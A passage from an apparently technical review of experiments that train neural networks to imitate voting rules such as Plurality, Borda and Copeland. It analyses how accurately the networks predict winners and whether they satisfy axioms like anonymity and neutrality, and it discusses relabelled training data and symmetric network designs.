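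Suppose we predict whether a wins from a weighted sum of the digits, choosing the weights that minimise the squared error under impartial culture. If the rule is anonymous, every voter's digits get the same weights. If it is neutral, "a above b" gets the same weight as "a above c", and "b above c" gets no weight, since swapping the names b and c would reverse its effect. The weighted sum is then a multiple of a's Borda score, plus a constant. In this encoding, Borda is therefore the best linear approximation to Plurality, Copeland and any other sensible rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike. A small network trained on few examples plausibly stays close to a linear function, and if it does, it will resemble Borda whichever rule produced the labels.

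Burka and colleagues also tried using the majority margin for each pair of alternatives as the input instead. Agreement with Borda then rose to nearly 100 percent, whichever labels the networks were trained on. Networks trained on Plurality winners could not have learned Plurality from this input, because the margins do not determine how many voters rank each alternative first.

### Profiles where the Condorcet and Borda winners differ

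A network can agree often with two rules at once because the rules usually elect the same alternative. In an appendix to the 2016 paper, Burka and colleagues therefore considered only profiles with a Condorcet winner and a different, unique Borda winner, like the five-voter profile in the opening section, where a is the Condorcet winner but Borda elects b. Only about 20 to 60 of every 1,000 test profiles qualified, so they combined 25 files of 1,000 profiles for each size of election. The table gives the percentage of these qualifying profiles on which the networks picked each winner. The rows do not always add up to 100 because the networks sometimes picked neither.

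| Alternatives | Voters | Trained on Condorcet winners: picked Condorcet / Borda winner | Trained on Borda winners: picked Condorcet / Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 77 / 23 | 1 / 99 |
| 3 | 9 | 51 / 49 | 5 / 95 |
| 3 | 11 | 19 / 81 | 5 / 95 |
| 4 | 7 | 23 / 77 | 13 / 87 |
| 4 | 9 | 22 / 76 | 19 / 81 |
| 4 | 11 | 29 / 68 | 26 / 72 |

With three alternatives and 11 voters, networks trained on Condorcet winners agreed with Copeland on 91 percent of all profiles. But where the Condorcet and Borda winners differed, the networks picked the Borda winner 81 percent of the time, even though every such profile in the training data was labeled with the Condorcet winner. A sample of 1,000 profiles contains only a few dozen of this kind, so a network can get nearly all of them wrong without increasing its average training loss much. With four alternatives and 11 voters, training on Condorcet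 winners rather than Borda winners made hardly any difference.

Ties also inflate the 91 percent figure. With three alternatives and an odd number of voters, a profile without a Condorcet winner is a cycle in which each alternative beats one other. All three then tie under Copeland, so any choice counts as agreement. This happened in about 8 percent of profiles. Burka and colleagues also give the figure without ties, which for three alternatives is how often the networks satisfied the Condorcet principle, leaving aside the few profiles on which they were undecided. With 11 voters, networks trained on Condorcet winners satisfied it in 90.7 percent of elections. Networks trained on Borda winners had the same rate, so training on Condorcet winners gave no improvement. With seven voters it did help, and the rate was 98.3 percent for networks trained on Condorcet winners and 92.1 percent for those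 trained on Borda winners.

This test can rule out that a network is following Copeland without showing that it is following Borda. The conference version by Burka, Puppe and colleagues, *And the winner is ... Chevalier de Borda*, also compares the networks on the same profiles with other rules, including 2-approval, which gives an alternative a point for every ballot that ranks it first or second. With three alternatives and 11 voters, the networks trained on Condorcet winners agreed with 2-approval on 87 percent of these profiles, more than with Borda. Frequent ties under 2-approval may explain part of the higher agreement, but these profiles alone are not enough to tell whether the networks resembled Borda or 2-approval more.

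These comparisons could not reveal a violation of neutrality or anonymity, because Burka and colleagues never gave a network the same election with the candidates' names or the ballots rearranged. Taking the majority choice of five networks could also have hidden erratic behaviour in any one of them.

### Larger samples and a different winner

Burka, Puppe and colleagues (2020) ran a second round of experiments in *Voting*, using different software and varying the number of training profiles from 100 to 3,000. They state that this work supersedes the 2016 results. The tendency towards Borda now depended on the sample size. With 11 voters and three alternatives, networks trained on Condorcet winners agreed most often with Copeland once the sample exceeded about 500 profiles. With four alternatives, this happened at about 1,100 profiles, and by 3,000 the networks agreed with Copeland on 97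 percent of profiles and with Borda on 91 percent. With five alternatives, Borda stayed ahead at every sample size, but its lead had shrunk by 3,000 profiles, when the networks agreed with Borda on 89.2 percent of profiles and with Copeland on 88.4 percent.

Sample size does not explain the whole change. With three alternatives, 11 voters and 1,000 sampled profiles, agreement with Copeland was 91.4 percent in 2016 and 97.6 percent in 2020, while agreement with Borda fell from 96.8 to 94.5 percent. The task and the number of profiles were the same, so the software or its settings must have caused the difference. The 81 percent result on profiles where the two winners differ therefore applies to one kind of network trained in one way, and we should not expect it elsewhere.

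Plurality remained the exception, as the networks hardly learned it at any sample size up to 3,000, and those trained on it still agreed with Borda most often. Burka and colleagues suggest that the input may contain too much superfluous information, since Plurality counts only the top choice on each ballot. The journal version, *Voting* (Burka, Puppe and colleagues, 2022), accordingly restricts the claim about Borda to networks trained on limited samples and concludes that the sample size needed varies greatly from rule to rule.

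The 2020 paper also goes too far in arguing that with enough data a network's choices "must necessarily converge" to those of the rule that supplied the labels. The universal approximation theorems apply to networks that are large enough, and the paper's networks had five or ten units in each hidden layer. Later experiments confirm that networks can learn Plurality with more resources. The network in the opening case trained on three million profiles and reached 95 percent accuracy, and a much larger perceptron, described below, learned Plurality almost perfectly.

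### Rules that are hard to compute

Copying a rule is useful in practice if the rule is slow to compute. The Kemeny rule elects the top alternative in the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. The Dodgson rule elects the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring alternatives on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Finding the winner under either rule can take impractically long when there are many alternatives.

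*Predicting the Winners of Borda, Kemeny and Dodgson Elections* (Kujawska, Slavkovik and Rückmann, 2020) tested several standard learning methods, including perceptrons, decision-tree ensembles and linear classifiers, on elections with 20 alternatives and 25 voters. The best accuracy was 99 percent for Borda, 85 percent for Kemeny and 89 percent for Dodgson.

Both Kemeny and Dodgson satisfy the Condorcet principle, which is one of the main reasons to prefer them to Borda. A network that copies either rule with 85 percent accuracy could still violate the principle in up to 15 percent of all elections. This is easy to test, even when the Kemeny winner takes a long time to compute, because finding a Condorcet winner only requires counting majorities. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes such fast approximations as useful but also cautions that they may not satisfy the axioms.

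### Larger networks and real ballots

Anil and Bao worked on a far larger scale, training networks with about ten million weights on elections with 2 to 99 voters and 2 to 29 candidates (3 to 10 for Kemeny). They compared a multi-layer perceptron with three designs that ignore the order of the voters: DeepSets, the Graph Isomorphism Network and the Set Transformer. The perceptron trained on about 61 million elections, and the other three on about 20 million each. Besides the rules already described, they used Maximin, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad.

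| Accuracy (%) | Plurality | Borda | Copeland | Maximin | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set Transformer | 100 | 99 | 82 | 80 | 94 |
| Graph Isomorphism Network | 100 | 99 | 81 | 77 | 82 |
| DeepSets | 100 | 96 | 83 | 78 | 89 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 100 | 95 | 81 | 75 | 76 |

On the synthetic elections, these networks match only Plurality and Borda "almost perfectly", although Hornischer and Terzopoulou say they match every rule that well when they have enough data. Plain Borda picks the same winner as Copeland in about 86 percent of elections with up to five alternatives, and the networks' scores for Copeland are hard to interpret without that comparison.

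The training elections came from a model that gives each voter a utility for each candidate and ranks the candidates by utility. Anil and Bao varied the model to represent polarised or indecisive voters, but always treated the candidates symmetrically. Every ranking is therefore equally likely, and the ballots follow impartial culture in all the variants. A network that copies Borda or Copeland receives only the rankings, so changing the variant does not give it a new test. The variants do matter for their other experiments, in which networks learned to maximise the voters' total utility.

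Anil and Bao ran a more demanding test by increasing the number of voters. They used Borda elections with up to 199 voters, twice as many as in training. The three designs that ignore voter order can process electorates of any size, but the perceptron's input has a fixed length, so they could not test it. The Set Transformer kept its 99 percent accuracy, the Graph Isomorphism Network reached 98 percent and DeepSets 95 percent. This is good evidence that the networks had not merely fitted the election sizes in the training data. It does not show whether they are neutral, since a network could slightly favour the first candidate in large and small electorates alike.

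For every rule except Kemeny, Anil and Bao removed elections with tied winners. This can exclude a substantial share of elections when there are many candidates. In the experiments by Burka and colleagues, Copeland had no unique winner in 19 percent of profiles with five alternatives and 11 voters. Removing ties also removes profiles on which a network that always names one winner must break an axiom. One such profile has one ballot each of a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Renaming a to b, b to c and c to a produces the same three ballots in a different order. An anonymous rule must therefore elect the same alternative as before, while a neutral rule must elect the renamed one. A network that satisfies anonymity by design and names a single winner must therefore violate neutrality on this profile.

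Anil and Bao then tested the networks on three sets of real rankings, without further training. The sets covered ten kinds of sushi, groups of three or four Netflix films, and four puzzles ranked by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Every network scored at least 96 percent for every rule. The perceptron's accuracy on Copeland rose from 81 percent on synthetic elections to between 96 and 98 percent on real ones, and its accuracy on Maximin rose from 75 percent to 97 or 98. Anil and Bao conclude that the winners of the synthetic elections are probably harder to determine than those of most real ones. The real elections were probably also easier because they had at most ten candidates, while the synthetic ones had up to 29.

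Easy elections raise accuracy because almost any reasonable method picks the right winner. If 60 of 99 voters rank a first, then Plurality, Copeland, Maximin and Kemeny all elect a, and Borda usually does too. If all these rules agree on the winner in 95 of 100 test elections, an exact copy of Borda would score at least 95 percent as a copy of Copeland, and only the other five elections could distinguish the two rules. Such a test set will probably also contain few violations of neutrality if a network's errors cluster near ties, as seems plausible. This is reassuring for someone who only wants to predict the outcomes of similar elections, but less so for a candidate who loses narrowly, because people most need the rule's principles to hold in close elections.

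These experiments show that networks can predict the winners of several rules well, and those of Plurality and Borda almost perfectly. But Anil and Bao warn against "over-reliance on the models" in real decisions before someone has carefully analysed their worst-case performance. Average accuracy over sampled elections cannot replace that analysis, and networks that compute quite different functions can have the same accuracy. On synthetic Copeland elections, the perceptron and the Graph Isomorphism Network both scored 81 percent. The Graph Isomorphism Network satisfies anonymity on every profile because of its design, whereas the perceptron may elect a different candidate when two voters exchange ballots.

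## Experiments that tested the axioms of accurate networks

Two equally accurate networks can differ in whether they satisfy anonymity, so the axioms must be tested separately. Hornischer and Terzopoulou built a framework for this, called axiomatic deep voting, which treats a trained network as a voting rule and checks it against the same axioms used to evaluate rules like Plurality and Borda. In their first experiment, they tested whether networks that accurately imitate a voting rule are also "correct for the right reasons", and concluded that they are not.

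### The design of the experiment

Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained three kinds of network on three rules (Plurality, Borda and Copeland) using profiles from four sampling models, which makes 36 combinations. Every network accepts elections with up to 77 voters and seven alternatives.

The simplest design is the multi-layer perceptron, which receives the ballots as one string of 3,773 digits, with seven digits for each of seven places on each of 77 ballots. Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe four hidden layers of 128 units, but the 500,487 weights they count match only two such layers. The difference may not matter much for accuracy, since they found about the same accuracy with two, four and six hidden layers.

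The convolutional network comes from image processing. It arranges the ballots in a grid, with a column for each voter and a row for each place, and treats the alternative in each cell like the colour of a pixel. Two small windows slide over the grid, one covering five successive places on a single ballot and the other covering the same place on five neighbouring ballots. Three ordinary layers then turn the detected patterns into winners. Neighbouring voters have nothing special in common, so Hornischer and Terzopoulou also tried placing similar ballots side by side, but this did not reliably improve the results.

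The word-embedding classifier, which produced the result in the opening case, adapts a method from language processing by treating each ranking as a word and each profile as a sentence. The Word2vec algorithm first gives every ranking a vector of 200 numbers, based on which rankings occur near one another in 100,000 sampled profiles. The network then averages all the ballots' vectors, which guarantees anonymity, and passes the average to a small perceptron.

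The classifier has no such protection for neutrality. With up to seven alternatives, there are 1! + 2! + … + 7! = 5,913 possible rankings, and the network stores a separate vector for each. These vectors make up almost all of its 1.2 million weights. The design does not relate the vector for b > a > c to the vector for a > b > c, although swapping the names a and b turns one ranking into the other.

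For each profile, Hornischer and Terzopoulou drew the numbers of voters and alternatives at random and sampled the ballots from impartial culture, a Mallows model, an urn model or a two-dimensional Euclidean model. They varied the Mallows spread from profile to profile, which earlier work had found makes the profiles resemble real elections more closely. They drew the urn model's parameter α from a distribution with a mean of 0.8. When α is 0.8 and there are many alternatives, the second voter casts the same ballot as the first about 44 percent of the time.

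Hornischer and Terzopoulou define loss as the rate at which the rule satisfies an axiom minus the rate at which the network does. A negative loss is a gain, which is possible for axioms that the rule sometimes violates.

### Results for each axiom

The three designs had similar accuracy. All of them learned Plurality best and Copeland worst. Their axiom results under impartial culture were as follows, and the other sampling models gave similar ones:

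| Axiom | Perceptron | Convolutional network | Word-embedding classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Large losses | Large losses | No loss, by design |
| Neutrality | Large losses | Large losses | Large losses |
| Pareto principle | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Condorcet principle | Gains on Plurality and Borda, small loss on Copeland | Loss on Plurality, no gain on Borda, small loss on Copeland | Gain on Plurality, no gain on Borda, small loss on Copeland |
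| Independence | Similar to Plurality and Borda, gain on Copeland | Similar to Plurality, gains on Borda and Copeland | Similar to Plurality and Borda, gain on Copeland |

The neutrality losses were large for every rule, design and sampling model. The word-embedding classifier trained on Plurality had an accuracy loss of 4.6 points and a neutrality loss of 19.5 points. Both figures slightly understate the network's errors, because about one test profile in seven has only one alternative, which leaves almost no room for error. Without those profiles, the losses would be about 5.4 and 23 points.

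The perceptron and the convolutional network also violated anonymity often, though they usually lost more on neutrality. This difference was smallest for networks trained on Plurality.

All the networks scored perfectly on the Pareto principle, but these scores are evidence only about small electorates. The sampling scheme implies that, under impartial culture, more than half of the test profiles had three voters or fewer, and some of these profiles had also appeared in training. For example, there are only 720 possible profiles with one voter and six alternatives, and each appeared about eight times on average in a network's training data.

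Some networks satisfied the Condorcet principle more often than the rule they copied. Plurality satisfied it on 73.25 percent of the profiles where the principle applies, and a network trained on Plurality did so on 79.75 percent. A network can do better than Plurality by mistakenly electing a Condorcet winner whom Plurality would not elect. But this gain of 6.5 points is probably too large to be entirely real, because the network's error rate was 4.6 percent and practically every error would have to favour such a winner. If the two rates come from separate samples of 400 profiles, their difference has a standard error of three points, so chance may explain much of the gain.

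Copeland always elects a Condorcet winner alone, so the Condorcet loss of a network that copies Copeland is its error rate on profiles with a Condorcet winner. Hornischer and Terzopoulou call these losses "rather small", although the networks copied Copeland less accurately than the other rules. This suggests that many of the errors occurred on profiles without a Condorcet winner, where Copeland often leaves several alternatives tied.

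The independence results are harder to interpret. All three networks trained on Copeland satisfied independence more often than Copeland does, possibly because they copied it imperfectly. Borda satisfies independence more often than Copeland, so a network that smooths out some of Copeland's abrupt changes could become more like Borda and satisfy the axiom more often too. Hornischer and Terzopoulou also warn that their independence test has high statistical variance.

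### How the errors cluster

The word-embedding classifier passed the neutrality test 80.5 percent of the time, far more often than it would have if its errors were independent across profiles. This suggests that its errors were concentrated in certain elections. With independent errors, it would pass only about 9 percent of elections with seven alternatives, as calculated earlier (0.954⁵¹ ≈ 0.09). Smaller elections have fewer versions to get wrong, so the pass rate would rise to 10 percent with six alternatives, 14 percent with five, 37 percent with four, 75 percent with three and 91 percent with two, where there are only two versions. The average over all seven sizes, including elections with a single alternative, would be 48 percent.

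The errors must cluster within elections of the same size, with some elections going wrong under many different namings and most under none or very few. Errors may also be concentrated in large elections, which are harder, but that alone can't explain the result. If all the errors fell on elections with six or seven alternatives, the error rate in those elections would be about 16 percent. Nearly all of them would then fail the test, and the overall pass rate would be five-sevenths, or 71 percent.

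Apart from sampling noise, the network gives the correct winners for at least three-quarters of the versions of a failing election, on average. The network errs on 4.6 percent of profiles, and at least 19.5 percent of profiles belong to groups in which renaming changes who wins. Even if every error lay in these groups, the error rate inside them would be 4.6/19.5, or about 24 percent. The rate would be lower if the test missed some violations or if some errors were consistent across all renamings.

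The 19.5 percent figure is the share of elections in which at least one of 50 renamings changes the outcome, and trying more renamings could only raise it. A single renaming changes the outcome in at most 9.2 percent of elections, because that share cannot exceed twice the network's error rate.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou say their results can be read as surprisingly bad or surprisingly good. They seem bad because a network that predicts Plurality so well should have "gotten the idea" of the rule, and anyone who has understood Plurality knows that names make no difference. They seem good because a profile passes only if the network does well on 50 permutations of it, while the accuracy test requires one correct answer.

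The clustering gives the favourable reading some support, because the network is much more consistent than it would be if the same number of errors were scattered. But that is a low standard, and a short program that counts first places would pass the neutrality test every time, however many renamings were tried. The network has learned something close to neutral, but its departures from neutrality still affect about one election in five.

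### Why accurate networks break neutrality

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that an accurate network may still violate axioms because a voting rule's outcome can change abruptly at ties, some axioms concern rare profiles, and training corrects one profile at a time. It also warns that numbering the voters and candidates in the input can introduce bias.

The rarity of relevant training examples can't explain the largest losses. Neutrality applies to every profile, so every training example was relevant to it, yet all the networks violated it often. The Pareto principle applied to only about 3 to 5 percent of the training profiles under impartial culture, and no network violated it in the test. Rarity may still matter for the Pareto principle in large electorates, which the test hardly covered.

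Near-ties probably explain where the errors occur. The network elects every alternative with an output above 0.5, so a small change in the outputs can change the winners when the contest is close. Impartial culture produces many close contests; with 77 voters and two alternatives, a single vote decides 18 percent of elections. The explanation also fits the clustering, because an election stays equally close when the candidates swap names. It fits the Pareto results for Plurality and Borda too. Under both rules, an alternative that all voters rank below another scores well below the winner, so a network would have to make a large error to elect it. But Hornischer and Terzopoulou do not break down the violations by margin of victory, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

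A rule can elect the wrong candidate in close elections and still be neutral, as the slightly wrong scoring rule in the discussion of learnability showed. A rule can violate neutrality only if its calculation uses the candidates' names.

All three networks violated neutrality, which their designs allow because they encode each alternative by its number. The networks learned from the same kind of profiles and labels and had similar accuracy, but they differed on anonymity. The perceptron and the convolutional network keep the voters in numbered slots, and both violated anonymity often. The word-embedding classifier never did, because averaging removes any information about who cast which ballot.

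Hornischer and Terzopoulou may have made the problem worse by how they generated elections of different sizes. An election with m alternatives always uses the first m names, so alternative a appears in every training profile and g in only one out of seven. If we ignore ties, a wins 37 percent of all training elections under impartial culture and g wins 2 percent. An ideal learner would learn that a has no advantage among elections of the same size, but a limited network could easily retain a slight bias towards a, which would matter in close contests. Voters' slots are similarly uneven, with the first filled in every profile and the 77th in only one out of 77.

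Caiata and colleagues renamed the alternatives at random in each training profile. If they used only the first m names for a profile with m alternatives, the renaming would not remove this imbalance, because g would still be absent from smaller elections. Checking whether the networks' errors favour a over g would test for its effect directly, but the reported rates do not show whether they do.

Uneven slots could also help explain why the networks lost more on neutrality than on anonymity. When dozens of ballots change places at once, small differences between the voters' slots tend to cancel out. Biases towards particular alternatives cancel out much less, because there are at most seven alternatives.

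Training also does little to remove these biases. The loss function compares the network's output on one profile with the correct winners, and never compares its outputs on two versions of the same election. Enough examples would make up for this, because a network that is right on every profile is also neutral. But the three million training profiles were divided among 539 combinations of electorate size and number of alternatives, which left only about 5,600 for each. With seven voters and three alternatives, only about one training profile in ten had even one renamed version of itself elsewhere in the training data. In large elections, practically none did. Any consistency across renamings must therefore come from generalisation, and a small inconsistency in close contests adds little to the average loss.

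These causes together explain the main pattern. The network approximates the rule well and errs mainly in close elections, its numbered inputs allow the errors to depend on names, and training only weakly discourages them.

### Anonymity and neutrality for single-winner rules

Hornischer and Terzopoulou instead interpret the difference between the two losses as a sign that the networks "take a stance" on a known tension between anonymity and neutrality and tend to favour anonymity. They explain in a footnote that no rule that always elects a single winner can satisfy both axioms.

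This is too strong as a claim about a fixed number of voters and alternatives. Majority rule with three voters and two alternatives always has a single winner and satisfies both axioms. But no single-winner rule can satisfy both when two voters disagree about two alternatives. Exchanging the alternatives' names gives the same two ballots in the opposite order, so anonymity requires the same winner and neutrality requires the other one. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives this proof and cites Hervé Moulin's exact condition. A single-winner rule cannot satisfy both axioms exactly when the number of alternatives is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, each greater than 1 and with repeats allowed.

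The largest elections in the experiment had 77 voters. The divisors of 77 greater than 1 are 7, 11 and 77. Since 7 is one of them, no rule can satisfy both axioms with seven alternatives. The obstacle is a larger version of the three-ballot cycle described earlier, in which eleven voters submit each of the seven rotations of a > b > c > d > e > f > g. With two to six alternatives, no sum of these divisors equals the number of alternatives, so a rule that satisfies both axioms exists.

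The experiment covers 462 combinations of up to 77 voters and two to seven alternatives. By Moulin's condition, a single-winner rule that satisfies anonymity and neutrality exists for 259 of them, or 56 percent. The footnote is correct only for a rule that has to cover all these sizes at once, because they include two voters and two alternatives, where no such rule exists.

The conflict becomes more common if the rule must also satisfy the Pareto principle. With nine voters and five alternatives, Moulin's condition permits a rule, because 5 is not a sum of 3s and 9s. But suppose three voters rank a > b > c > d > e, three rank b > c > a > d > e and three rank c > a > b > d > e. Rotating the names a, b and c reproduces the ballots, so a single winner would have to be d or e. The Pareto principle excludes both, because every voter ranks them below a. The three axioms conflict whenever the number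 of voters is divisible by a prime no greater than the number of alternatives. Only 151 of the 462 combinations avoid this conflict. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) likewise concludes that in most cases no single-winner rule satisfies all three axioms.

Anonymity and neutrality don't conflict for these networks, because they can elect several alternatives. Plurality, Borda and Copeland satisfy both axioms by allowing ties, and a perfect copy would do the same. Even for single-winner rules, the axioms conflict only on certain symmetric profiles. Xia proves that any rule satisfying both axioms has a tie-breaking method that preserves them on every profile where this is possible. With many voters and more than a few alternatives, few sampled profiles have the necessary symmetry, so the conflict can't explain losses of around 20 points. The networks' greater losses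 on neutrality more likely result from their design and training than from a trade-off between the axioms.

### Whether the tests reveal reasons

The axiom checks use only a network's inputs and outputs. They can show which function the network computes, at least on the sampled profiles, but not how it computes it. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways will always have the same axiom rates, so the checks can't establish that a network is correct or incorrect "for the right reasons."

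A giant table that lists Plurality's winners for every profile would satisfy every axiom that Plurality satisfies, even though looking up an election in it involves no counting of first places and nothing resembling an idea of equal treatment. Conversely, a network might count each candidate's first places correctly but compare the totals with a slight bias towards candidate a. It would fail the neutrality test in close elections, even though most of its calculation follows Plurality exactly.

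If renaming the candidates changes which one wins, their names must have influenced the result, so the network cannot be using a method that treats all names alike. Passing the test rules out much less, so the negative answer is better supported than a positive one would have been, although it doesn't show what the network does instead.

"Reasons" can also mean reasons for accepting an election result, which do not depend on the network's inner workings. Neutrality is one such reason, because losing candidates can then be sure that they did not lose on account of their names. This assurance depends only on how votes map to winners, so a lookup table for Plurality would provide it, while the tested networks do not. Hornischer and Terzopoulou's conclusion that the networks' outputs "do not come with a guarantee" of respecting the principles is therefore well supported. The stronger contrast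 in their abstract, between "mimicking outcomes and reasoning", would need evidence from inside the networks. As future work, they propose extracting a readable description of the rule that a network has learned.

### How far the results extend

The neutrality losses appeared in every combination that Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one design or sampling model. Their exact sizes are less certain, because the reported results come from one fixed random seed. To check their training method, Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained each design ten times on different portions of 100,000 Plurality profiles, with up to 55 voters and five alternatives. Accuracy ranged from 95.8 to 99.9 percent for the word-embedding classifier and from 93.7 to 96.0 percent for the perceptron. This check did not include the axioms, but the most accurate word-embedding classifier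 made about one-fortieth as many errors as the least accurate, and would presumably have a much smaller neutrality loss.

The networks were also small, with between half a million and two million weights, and Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained them on a laptop without a graphics processor. Anil and Bao used other designs that copied Plurality almost perfectly. Those designs may therefore have much smaller neutrality losses on that rule, but Anil and Bao did not measure the losses.

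The designs that Hornischer and Terzopoulou recommend for future tests include those that Anil and Bao used, such as DeepSets and the Set Transformer. These designs would satisfy anonymity, as the word-embedding classifier does, but they could still violate neutrality because they receive each alternative in the same numbered form.

The closest thing to a replication is a master's thesis from Utrecht University, *Voting Theory and Machine Learning* (Pu, 2025). Pu trained a hierarchical transformer on Plurality, Borda and Copeland, using one component to encode the voters' preferences and another to encode the collective decision. The transformer predicted the winners accurately and satisfied the axioms nearly as well as the rules do, especially anonymity. This suggests that large drops in axiom satisfaction are not inevitable for accurate networks. However, Pu used a loss function based on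 the axioms, so the improvement may come from that function and not from the transformer.

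## Adding relabelled examples or building the symmetry in

There are two ways to repair a network that copies a voting rule accurately but violates anonymity or neutrality. One is to add copies of training profiles with the voters or alternatives relabelled. In the voting experiments, these relabelled examples have worked no better than ordinary ones. The other is to choose a design that satisfies the axiom exactly, whatever its trained weights are. For neutrality, this either takes much more computation or restricts the rules that the network can represent.

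### Training on relabelled profiles

Data augmentation creates extra training examples by transforming existing ones. In voting, the axioms determine the labels of the new examples, so we don't have to run the rule again. If a wins a profile and we exchange the names a and b on every ballot, neutrality implies that b wins the new profile. If we exchange two voters' ballots, anonymity implies that the winner stays the same. Lirong Xia proposed this kind of training in 2013, and as far as Hornischer and Terzopoulou know, their second experiment was the first to test it.

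They asked whether training on relabelled profiles raises axiom satisfaction without lowering accuracy and, if so, whether it works better than training on equally many freshly sampled profiles. The comparison with fresh profiles matters because more training of any kind may improve a network.

In the first version of the experiment, a network was trained on sampled profiles and then copied. One copy continued training on relabelled versions of the profiles it had already seen, and the other on the same number of new profiles. In almost every comparison, the convolutional network and the word-embedding classifier satisfied neutrality less often after training on relabelled profiles than after training on new ones. The perceptron's results were mixed. Accuracy was usually about the same, but the convolutional network's accuracy was in some cases up to 10 percent lower with relabelled profiles.

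This comparison puts relabelling at a disadvantage, because the network trained on relabelled profiles stops receiving newly sampled ones. In the second version, every training batch therefore contained a fixed share of new profiles, and relabelled versions of those profiles filled the rest. With a batch of 200 and a share of 10 percent, each batch has 20 new profiles and nine relabelled versions of each. Over the 5,000 training steps, the network trains on 100,000 sampled profiles instead of a million.

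Accuracy and neutrality were both poor when less than 10 percent of the profiles were fresh. From 10 percent upwards, accuracy varied by no more than 5 percent. Neutrality hardly depended on the share of fresh profiles for the convolutional network. The same was true for the perceptron trained on Borda once the share reached 25 percent. In the other cases, neutrality was highest when all the profiles were fresh, with negligible exceptions.

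Hornischer and Terzopoulou found that relabelled profiles could raise axiom satisfaction without hurting accuracy, but not reliably more than equally many fresh profiles did. The paper's abstract obscures this distinction by stating that training with axiom-specific data "does not enhance alignment with those axioms". It also omits that ten percent fresh data was enough to keep the accuracy of the perceptron and the word-embedding classifier close to its usual level, which would help anyone with few real elections to train on.

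### Why fresh profiles work as well

Under impartial culture, renaming the candidates in a profile does not change its probability, so a large fresh sample already contains every naming in roughly equal proportions. Random relabelling therefore leaves the expected loss that training minimises unchanged. It only replaces some new elections with renamed copies of old ones, and a network learns less about a rule from ten versions of each of 20 elections than from 200 different elections. Relabelling should help more if the sampling model favours certain candidates or if fresh profiles run out.

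Theoretical work on other symmetries also gives little reason to expect exact neutrality from augmentation. According to *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025), a network that is already symmetric stays symmetric when trained on augmented data, under certain design conditions. But a network with random starting weights is not symmetric, and the result does not imply that training will make it symmetric. The paper adds a form of regularisation that draws the network towards symmetry.

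The number of transformed copies matters too. Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman (2026), in *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models*, studied continuous symmetries in physics and found that the symmetry error falls with the square root of the number of random transformations, so halving it takes four times as many. A systematically chosen set of transformations made polynomial models exactly symmetric. The closest equivalent in voting would be to train on all 120 relabelled versions of a five-candidate election, but a neural network is not a polynomial model and might still violate neutrality.

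Augmentation can work well when the network's design suits the symmetry. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes. A few transformed copies of each shape were enough for the transformers to learn that moving, rotating or resizing a shape does not change its class. They learned this poorly for transformations that distort angles, even with many copies. One reason is that a transformer compares points by their inner products, which rotation preserves.

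Renaming candidates similarly preserves the inner product of two ballots if each ballot is a string of one-hot codes (a single 1 for each alternative, as in Hornischer and Terzopoulou's encoding), because the inner product is the number of positions in which both ballots rank the same candidate. A transformer might therefore learn neutrality from relabelled profiles more easily than the networks in the voting experiment did. This is only a guess, since Hornischer and Terzopoulou did not test transformers.

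### Averaging over ballots

A network satisfies anonymity by design if it combines the ballots in a way that does not depend on their order. DeepSets does this in three steps. An encoder φ turns each ballot into a list of numbers, without looking at the other ballots. The network then adds up or averages these lists. Finally, a decoder ρ turns the result into a score for each candidate:

G(P) = ρ((φ(P₁) + … + φ(Pₙ))/n)

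Swapping two ballots only swaps two terms of the sum, so the decoder receives the same input, apart from tiny rounding errors. This holds for any weights in φ and ρ, including the random ones before training. The word-embedding classifier works the same way, with a stored vector for each ranking as its encoder.

The average loses the order of the ballots but can keep everything that the three main rules need. In the five-voter profile from the opening section, three voters rank a > b > c and two rank b > c > a:

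| Encoder's output for each ballot | a > b > c | b > c > a | Average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place for a, b, c | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | a (Plurality) |
| Borda points for a, b, c | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 1.2, 1.4, 0.4 | b (Borda) |
| Is a above b, a above c, b above c? | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.6, 1 | a (Copeland) |

For Plurality and Borda, the decoder picks the candidate with the largest average. For Copeland, it treats every average above 0.5 as a majority and counts each candidate's victories. A trained encoder need not use any of these codes, but the example shows that a network that averages can still compute all three rules.

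In DeepSets, the ballots affect one another only through the sum. The other two designs that Anil and Bao tested let them interact earlier. Their Graph Isomorphism Network treats each ballot as a node connected to all the others. In each layer, a node adds the other nodes' vectors to a multiple of its own and passes the result through a small perceptron. The Set Transformer uses attention, which compares each ballot's vector with all the others and takes an average weighted by those comparisons. It also learns how to weight the ballots in the final pooling step. In both designs, reordering the ballots reorders the intermediate vectors in the same way, and the final pooling removes the order. The added interactions do not strengthen the guarantee of anonymity, but they may make complicated rules easier to learn. The Set Transformer was the most accurate of these networks on Kemeny.

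None of the three designs guarantees neutrality, because the encoder receives each candidate as a numbered position in a string. One-hot codes avoid implying that candidate 3 is larger than candidate 2, but each candidate still has its own input digits, and each digit has its own weights. If training leaves the weights for candidate a slightly different from those for candidate b, exchanging the two names can change the winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* therefore overstates the designs' theoretical fit to "anonymity/neutrality".

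Anil and Bao point out that the same designs could guarantee neutrality if they treated the candidates, rather than the voters, as the set. Each candidate would then be described by its place on ballot 1, ballot 2 and so on. But this numbers the voters, so the network would no longer guarantee anonymity.

### A graph of voters and candidates

A network can treat voters alike and candidates alike by representing each one as a node in a graph. Hao Xiang Li, Yash Shah and Lorenzo Giusti use such a graph in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*. Each node starts with a label that marks it only as a voter or a candidate. A link joins each voter to each candidate and carries a score of 1 − r/m, where r is the candidate's place on that voter's ballot and m is the number of candidates.

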